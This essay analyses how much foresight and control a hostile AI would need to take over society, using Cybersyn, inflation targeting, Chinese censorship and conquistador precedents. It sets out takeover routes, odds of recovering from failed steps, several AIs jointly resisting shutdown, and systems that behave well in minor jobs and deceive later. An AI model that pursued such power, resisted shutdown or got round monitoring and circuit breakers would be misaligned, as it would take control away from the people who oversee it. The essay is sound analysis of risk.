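
The limits calculated above are for the worst possible disturbances, so they would hold even if an enemy chose every disturbance, as long as none was larger than 1. They don't cover an enemy who causes larger disturbances, falsifies the readings or destroys the levers. People trying to stop an AI would probably do all three.

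### Project Cybersyn

In 1971 Chile's socialist government tried to run much of its industry by feedback. President Salvador Allende was nationalising companies faster than officials could learn to manage them. In *Project Cybersyn*, Medina describes how Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development agency, invited the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help. Beer had spent years applying cybernetics to companies.

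Their design had four parts. Telex machines (typewriters connected by a network) would carry production figures from the factories to the capital. A program on the project's one mainframe computer would look for unusual changes in the figures and warn of trouble. A simulator would let ministers try out economic policies, and an operations room would display everything. The team got started quickly because the state telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines in storage.

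Most of Project Cybersyn was never much use. Cosma Shalizi concludes in the notebook *Project Cybersyn* (2022) that the warnings came back too slowly to catch problems early. Busy managers therefore had little reason to send their figures promptly. The screens in the operations room showed slides that designers had drawn by hand.

The telex network did prove useful in a crisis it wasn't designed for. In October 1972, truck owners across the country went on strike, hoping to halt the economy. Officials used the network to find out which roads were open and to send the trucks they still controlled where they were needed most. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day.

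In *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, Edwards (2026) tries to measure how much this helped. The strike cut industrial output by about 9 per cent. Four industries that the government had given priority did an average of 17 index points better than his model predicted. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because a gap that large between priority and other industries would appear by chance about one time in ten. The benefit was also concentrated in industries that were easy to protect, with simple supply chains and help from the army. Food and drink producers, who needed coordination most, gained nothing measurable from priority.

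The strike ended when Allende brought generals into his cabinet, so at most the network gave him more time and a better bargaining position. When the truck owners struck again in August 1973, officials could still use the network to see where the trucks were, but it couldn't stop people from attacking them. On 11 September the armed forces overthrew the government, less than two years after Beer arrived.

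A modern system would not have Cybersyn's delays. Shalizi remarks that the software would now run on anyone's phone. But even before the coup, Flores had come to believe that the system could do nothing about Chile's inflation, its lack of foreign credit or the threat of violence. Faster computers would not have solved these problems, because the government had too few policy tools and its opponents had more force.

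### Inflation targeting

Central banks have had much more success with a much narrower aim. New Zealand adopted the first formal inflation target in 1990, and dozens of countries have copied it. The bank tracks the average level of prices without planning any individual price. It raises interest rates when inflation looks likely to be too high, which discourages borrowing and spending, and lowers them when inflation looks likely to be too low.

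British inflation passed 20 per cent in 1975. The government adopted an inflation target in 1992 and let the Bank of England set interest rates from 1997. For almost ten years after that, inflation stayed within one percentage point of the target, which few attempts to steer a whole society have matched.

However, economists disagree about how much of this the banks achieved. Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the early 1990s with 13 that did not. Inflation fell and became steadier in both groups. It improved more in the countries with targets, but those countries had started with worse inflation. After adjusting for this, Ball and Sheridan found no clear benefit from targeting.

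Delay is the main technical difficulty. Changes in interest rates take up to about two years to have their full effect on inflation, so a central bank that reacted only to the latest figures could end up like the planner in the table. It has to act on a forecast about two years ahead. In May 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 2.5 per cent. Inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, after the pandemic had disrupted supplies and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. The Bank raised interest rates from 0.1 to 5.25 per cent, and inflation was back at its 2 per cent target in May 2024.

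The Bank still got inflation back to its target after a badly wrong forecast, though it took nearly three years and some of the fall came from cheaper energy. When the delay is long, a planner who steers by feedback can make large errors for a while, but not forever. The Bank also had advantages that a hostile planner would lack: a legal lever that nobody could easily take away, honest statistics, and a public that mostly wanted it to succeed. Expectations had ruined earlier policies in the way the Lucas critique describes, but they helped the Bank as long as people believed in the target.

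### Censorship in China

China's government has controlled what its citizens can read online since the late 1990s, against the wishes of at least some of them. It blocks many foreign websites and requires Chinese companies to delete forbidden posts. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before the censors could remove them. In a 2013 paper, they reported that even harsh criticism of the government often survived. The censors concentrated on posts that might lead to protests or other collective action, and usually deleted them within a day.

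The censors steer by feedback, watching for the few topics that are starting to grow and suppressing them early. They don't need to predict which local scandal will cause anger next month, just as a planner who corrects only the unstable quantities doesn't need to forecast all of them. By leaving complaints alone, the leadership may also learn which local officials are unpopular.

Censorship can work even when people can get around it, partly because many don't look for what it blocks. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools for bypassing the blocks. Nearly half never used them, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. When Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news for a few months, many kept reading it afterwards and their political views changed.

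Chinese censorship has also failed at times. When the government suddenly blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, many users got tools to evade the block, which also let them reach other forbidden sites. In November 2022, after a deadly fire in Ürümqi, people in several cities protested against Covid restrictions by holding up blank sheets of paper. News of the protests spread faster than the censors could delete it. Within weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions, though the economy and the spread of the virus were also pressing it to do so.

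Censorship can also keep the government itself uninformed, because punishing people for reporting bad news is likely to delay the next report. At the end of 2019 the doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in Wuhan about a new illness, and the police reprimanded him for spreading rumours.

The Communist Party has stayed in power throughout this quarter-century, which is what it cares about most. Nobody can say how much censorship contributed, because the Party also had the police, the army and a long period of economic growth to help it. It has much less control over other things, such as the number of births. It has allowed all couples to have a second child since 2016 and a third since 2021, and has urged them to do so, but births fell from about 18 million in 2016 to about 9 million in 2023.

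## How much foresight and control a takeover would need

Keeping power, as the Chinese Communist Party has done, is evidently much easier than making a society do something specific, such as have more children. The difference matters because the first step of the critics' argument is that a planner can steer a society to a distant outcome only if the society is highly legible, predictable and directable. Some ways of taking power need far less of these properties than others.

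### Three routes to power

| Route | Knowledge of society | Forecasts | Levers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long chain of manipulations | Private facts about everyone in the chain | How each person will react, perhaps years ahead | Small nudges with exactly known effects |
| Gathering money and allies, with constant correction | Who wants what, learned along the way | Only as far as the delay before feedback arrives | Trade, promises and threats |
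| Overwhelming force or technology | Who could interfere, and how soon | How well the technology will work | The technology itself |

The story about the engineer's tone of voice belongs in the first row. This route is the most demanding because one wrong guess ruins everything that follows. For example, a plan of 20 steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of working, succeeds only 12 per cent of the time if the planner can't repeat a step.

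If the planner can retry a failed step unless the failure has exposed it, which happens after one failure in five, each step eventually works with probability 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.02), or about 98 per cent. The whole plan then works about 64 per cent of the time. This gain comes entirely from the ability to recover from failures, since the planner's forecasts are no better than before.

A takeover by force or technology would need knowledge of physics and engineering in place of most knowledge of society. Chaos in people's brains has no effect on whether a weapon works. But inventing things is also uncertain, since it usually takes experiments, equipment and suppliers, and somebody may notice. In an essay for AI Impacts, Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. This is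 a good reason to doubt that an AI slightly cleverer than one person could complete such a project alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that a superintelligence could, because a superintelligence by definition outperforms organised groups as well.

### Small forces that conquered large societies

History has some evidence about the middle route. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three small European forces that took over places they barely understood. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, knowing little more than rumours of a rich empire, and two years later he ruled it. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at their first meeting. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European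 soldiers.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' weapons were better than their opponents', but not by enough to explain these results. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country much better. He guesses that the conquerors also had more experience of strategy and diplomacy. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings new allies for the next battle. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors.

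A standard result in probability, the gambler's ruin, shows why a small start need not matter. Suppose a conqueror has 5 units of strength, everyone else together has 9,995, and each contest moves one unit from the loser to the winner. If each contest is an even bet, the conqueror's chance of ending up with everything is 5/10,000, or 0.05 per cent. If the conqueror wins 60 per cent of the contests, the chance is about

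1 − (0.4/0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.87.

Making the rest of the world ten times bigger hardly changes this figure, because nearly all the danger comes at the start, when a few defeats in a row can eliminate the conqueror. A conqueror who starts with a single unit fails two times in three. However, the model assumes that opponents fight one at a time and never join forces.

Kokotajlo's critics object that local people did most of the conquering. Several peoples resented Aztec rule and were already looking for allies against it, so Cortés was useful to them. They also supplied much of the knowledge he lacked. He could speak to the Aztecs only through interpreters, above all an enslaved woman called Malintzin. So some people on the winning side understood the society, even if the Spaniards did not. This is evidence against the idea that conquest needs no local knowledge, but it is not very reassuring, because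 an AI could also get such knowledge from human allies.

Disease is the most common objection. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, part of a history textbook, attributes the fall of Tenochtitlán as much to smallpox as to military resources and strategy. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox arrived after Cortés had fled the city, and that it struck Cortés's allies too. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories.

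The reply is only partly convincing, since an epidemic can destroy a chain of command long before an empire runs out of soldiers. Disease probably mattered even more in Peru, where an epidemic had killed the emperor and his heir, leading to a civil war just before Pizarro arrived. Afonso had no such help, but he wanted ports rather than a whole empire.

Anyone who looks for successful conquerors will find some, and may also forget the ones who failed. Kokotajlo denies that he picked only successes. He points out that all three men came from the same corner of Europe within about 30 years, and that he had never heard of Afonso until he looked for a third case. But when a listener asked about failures, he estimated that between six and twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly ended the same way. Europeans also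 failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, partly because malaria killed so many of them.

These cases show that a small force can take over a society it barely understands, but not that it usually will. They also differ importantly from an AI takeover because the Aztecs had no way to reach Spain, whereas people can walk into the data centres that an AI runs on, at least in the early stages.

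### Destroying a society and directing it

Conquering Mexico gave the Spanish only limited control over it. Readers who discussed Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the conquerors mostly ruled through local nobles and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. They gained direct control only slowly, and rebellions went on for centuries. The conquerors did get enormous amounts of silver, but so much reached Spain that prices there rose, which nobody had planned.

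Destroying a society takes even less understanding. Smallpox killed millions of people in the Americas without any plan. Displacing people takes somewhat more, because the newcomers have to support themselves, but settlers on the east coast of North America needed land, not the obedience of the people living there. Making a society reach a precise goal is by far the hardest, and most of the evidence against planners concerns this task. Cybersyn's designers wanted Chile's factories to produce more, and central banks want inflation at 2 per cent. A planner that didn't care about production or prices could ignore most of what makes these jobs difficult.

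How much steering a hostile AI would need therefore depends largely on whether it could manage without people. If it relied on them to run power stations and make computer chips, it would have to keep a complicated economy going. But it wouldn't have to design that economy, because most people already work for wages and the AI would only need them to continue. With good enough robots, it wouldn't need people to work at all. The critics' argument is therefore weakest as a reason to doubt the worst outcomes, and much stronger as a reason to doubt that an AI could keep human society and perfect it according to a detailed scheme.

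### Opponents with AI of their own

Barak and Edelman think it is a mistake to compare a superintelligence with people as they are now, because its opponents will have AI too. They distinguish short-term AI, which produces work people can judge on delivery, such as a program or a bridge design, from long-term AI, which pursues a strategy over years. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a firm that consists entirely of AI.

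On their account, people could lose control only if both of these claims are true:

1. Somebody builds a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals are powerful.

If the second claim is false, people can get equally powerful help from short-term AI and use it to defend themselves, for example by proving that important software has no security holes. Barak and Edelman accept the first claim for the sake of argument but doubt the second, partly because extra intelligence seems to help less with longer-term plans.

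Another reason is that training by reinforcement learning rewards an AI for reaching a goal, so an AI that never reaches it learns very little. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, an attempt with 100 steps avoids all dead ends 37 per cent of the time, but an attempt with 1,000 steps does so only about once in 23,000 tries. Developers can reduce this difficulty by rewarding progress along the way.

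Barak and Edelman's own footnotes contain some of the best evidence against their view. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams pairing a person with a chess engine consistently beat engines playing alone. Since DeepMind released AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams, presumably because the person would add nothing. If business or war is like chess in this respect, the firm with a human chief executive would eventually lose.

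Grace suggests three advantages that an AI acting for itself might have over a person with AI tools. Nobody may have built an equivalent tool, an AI can keep the final goal in mind during every part of the work, and using one's own ability is quicker than using a tool. Speed matters much more when a situation changes by the minute than for a single large decision, such as choosing a mortgage, where there is time to use a calculator. Grace guesses that the overall gap might be small for large, important tasks, but a takeover attempt could easily include some very fast tasks.

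The human chief executive also has to trust the AI advisers. In Kokotajlo's scenario, people lose control because they accept AI's help. One group of people with AI advisers defeats everybody else, and the advisers then turn out to be the real rulers. Barak and Edelman would want the advisers to explain each recommendation in terms that people can check, such as revenue or market share. That should work for many business decisions, but it works less well for a strategy whose benefits appear only after years, which is the kind of advice a ruler might most want.

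Barak and Edelman's argument is stronger on how such a contest would begin. At first, people would have nearly all the money, factories and soldiers, which would give them the advantage if both sides had equally good engineers.

### From capability to power

An AI would therefore need to turn its abilities into resources. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI's *capability* from its *power*, or its ability to change its environment. They expect capability to keep growing and think people should stop it from turning into power. They recommend existing engineering methods, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does and using circuit breakers that shut it down when it crosses a set limit.

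Grace illustrates the same distinction by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the world. Bob's power comes from the society around him. An AI could learn much of that society's knowledge by reading, perhaps better than any person could. But other people would decide whether to give it a bank account, legal rights or a senior job, and its earnings would normally go to its owners.

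However, people may hand over the power willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test a system in minor jobs before they trust it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible tried to steal them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before it ran a factory. But a more capable system might behave well in minor jobs and misbehave only once it had a major one. They consider this kind of deception an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI to help. These methods may well work on systems not much more capable than their inspectors, but it is less clear that they would work on a superintelligence, a concept Narayanan and Kapoor reject as incoherent in its usual form.

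They also exclude military AI because they think it needs a deeper analysis. This leaves a large gap in the argument, since armies turn capability into power more directly than any other institution, and the US military already uses AI in targeting.

### Several AI systems at once

Several companies and countries are building powerful AI systems, though most takeover stories include only one. Each system would find the world harder to predict if the others were acting too, because it couldn't see their plans and they would respond to its own. In the model of steering, the rivals' actions are part of the disturbance, w(t). If 100 rivals each push on society as hard as the planner does, and in independent directions, their combined push is typically √100, or 10, times as strong as the planner's.

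Automated systems can also react to one another faster than people can follow. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Narayanan and Kapoor write that automated trading may have contributed to the crash, and that it led to new limits on trading.

This unpredictability makes planning harder, but it doesn't necessarily protect everyone else. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's followers fought a civil war, but neither dispute saved the empires they had invaded. The rivals' pushes also may not be independent. If 100 AIs all want to stop people from switching them off, their efforts add up to 100 times one AI's effort, instead of the roughly 10 times expected if their pushes were independent.

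Rivalry could also make an AI act too early. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* considers AIs that expect to become weaker relative to others. An AI that has a 10 per cent chance of taking control now, and expects only a 2 per cent chance after a stronger rival appears, has a reason to try now even though it will probably fail. A failed attempt would warn people, who could then tighten their controls before a stronger system tried. The warning would help only if the attempt did limited damage and governments acted on the warning.

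### Institutions that run on AI

People may make their society much more legible and easier to direct by letting AI run its institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI-run government promises more predictability and control than human bureaucracies offer. In an ordinary tax office, much of the knowledge is in the heads of the staff, who may ignore an order or leak it. If software makes the decisions, the office can record every one, test a new rule on a million old cases and then apply it nationwide with one update.

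This would remove several obstacles that have frustrated planners. An AI that wants to influence 1,000 human officials has to approach many of them separately, and any of them might report it. If all 1,000 offices use the same model, it only has to alter that model. People might also understand their own institutions less well. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that letting AI handle larger tasks from start to finish makes its work less legible and harder to control, though they expect this danger to discourage organisations from delegating too much.

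The main argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't require a planner at all. In outline, it goes as follows.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
2. AI increasingly replaces that work and thought.
3. Firms and governments that keep people in important roles fall behind competitors that don't.
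4. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in others, because economic power, for example, also shapes politics and culture.
5. So people could permanently lose control of the systems they depend on, even if no AI ever tries to take it from them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional process that involves many agents and has no single defining event. Limits on foresight don't protect against it, because it doesn't require anyone to foresee anything. They may even make it worse, since people can't easily see how far it has gone.

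The same limits also cast doubt on predictions of such a decline, because it would involve a whole society over many years. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper includes only feedback that strengthens the trend. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and Jedlička expects that the mere prospect of very advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. The criticism is fair, but resistance also needs leverage. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and according to the second step of the argument, employers will need them less and less.

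A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Let x be the share of their influence that people have lost. Suppose that competition makes x grow by 10 per cent a year, and that resistance slows this growth by up to 15 percentage points but weakens as people lose influence:

yearly growth of x = 0.10 − 0.15 × (1 − x)

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the turning point comes when people have lost a third of their influence. If they have lost less, they gradually win it back; at a tenth, for instance, the growth rate is −3.5 per cent. If they have lost more, the loss continues however hard they resist, and at half the rate is +2.5 per cent. Nobody has measured the real numbers, so it isn't known whether such a turning point exists or how near it might be.
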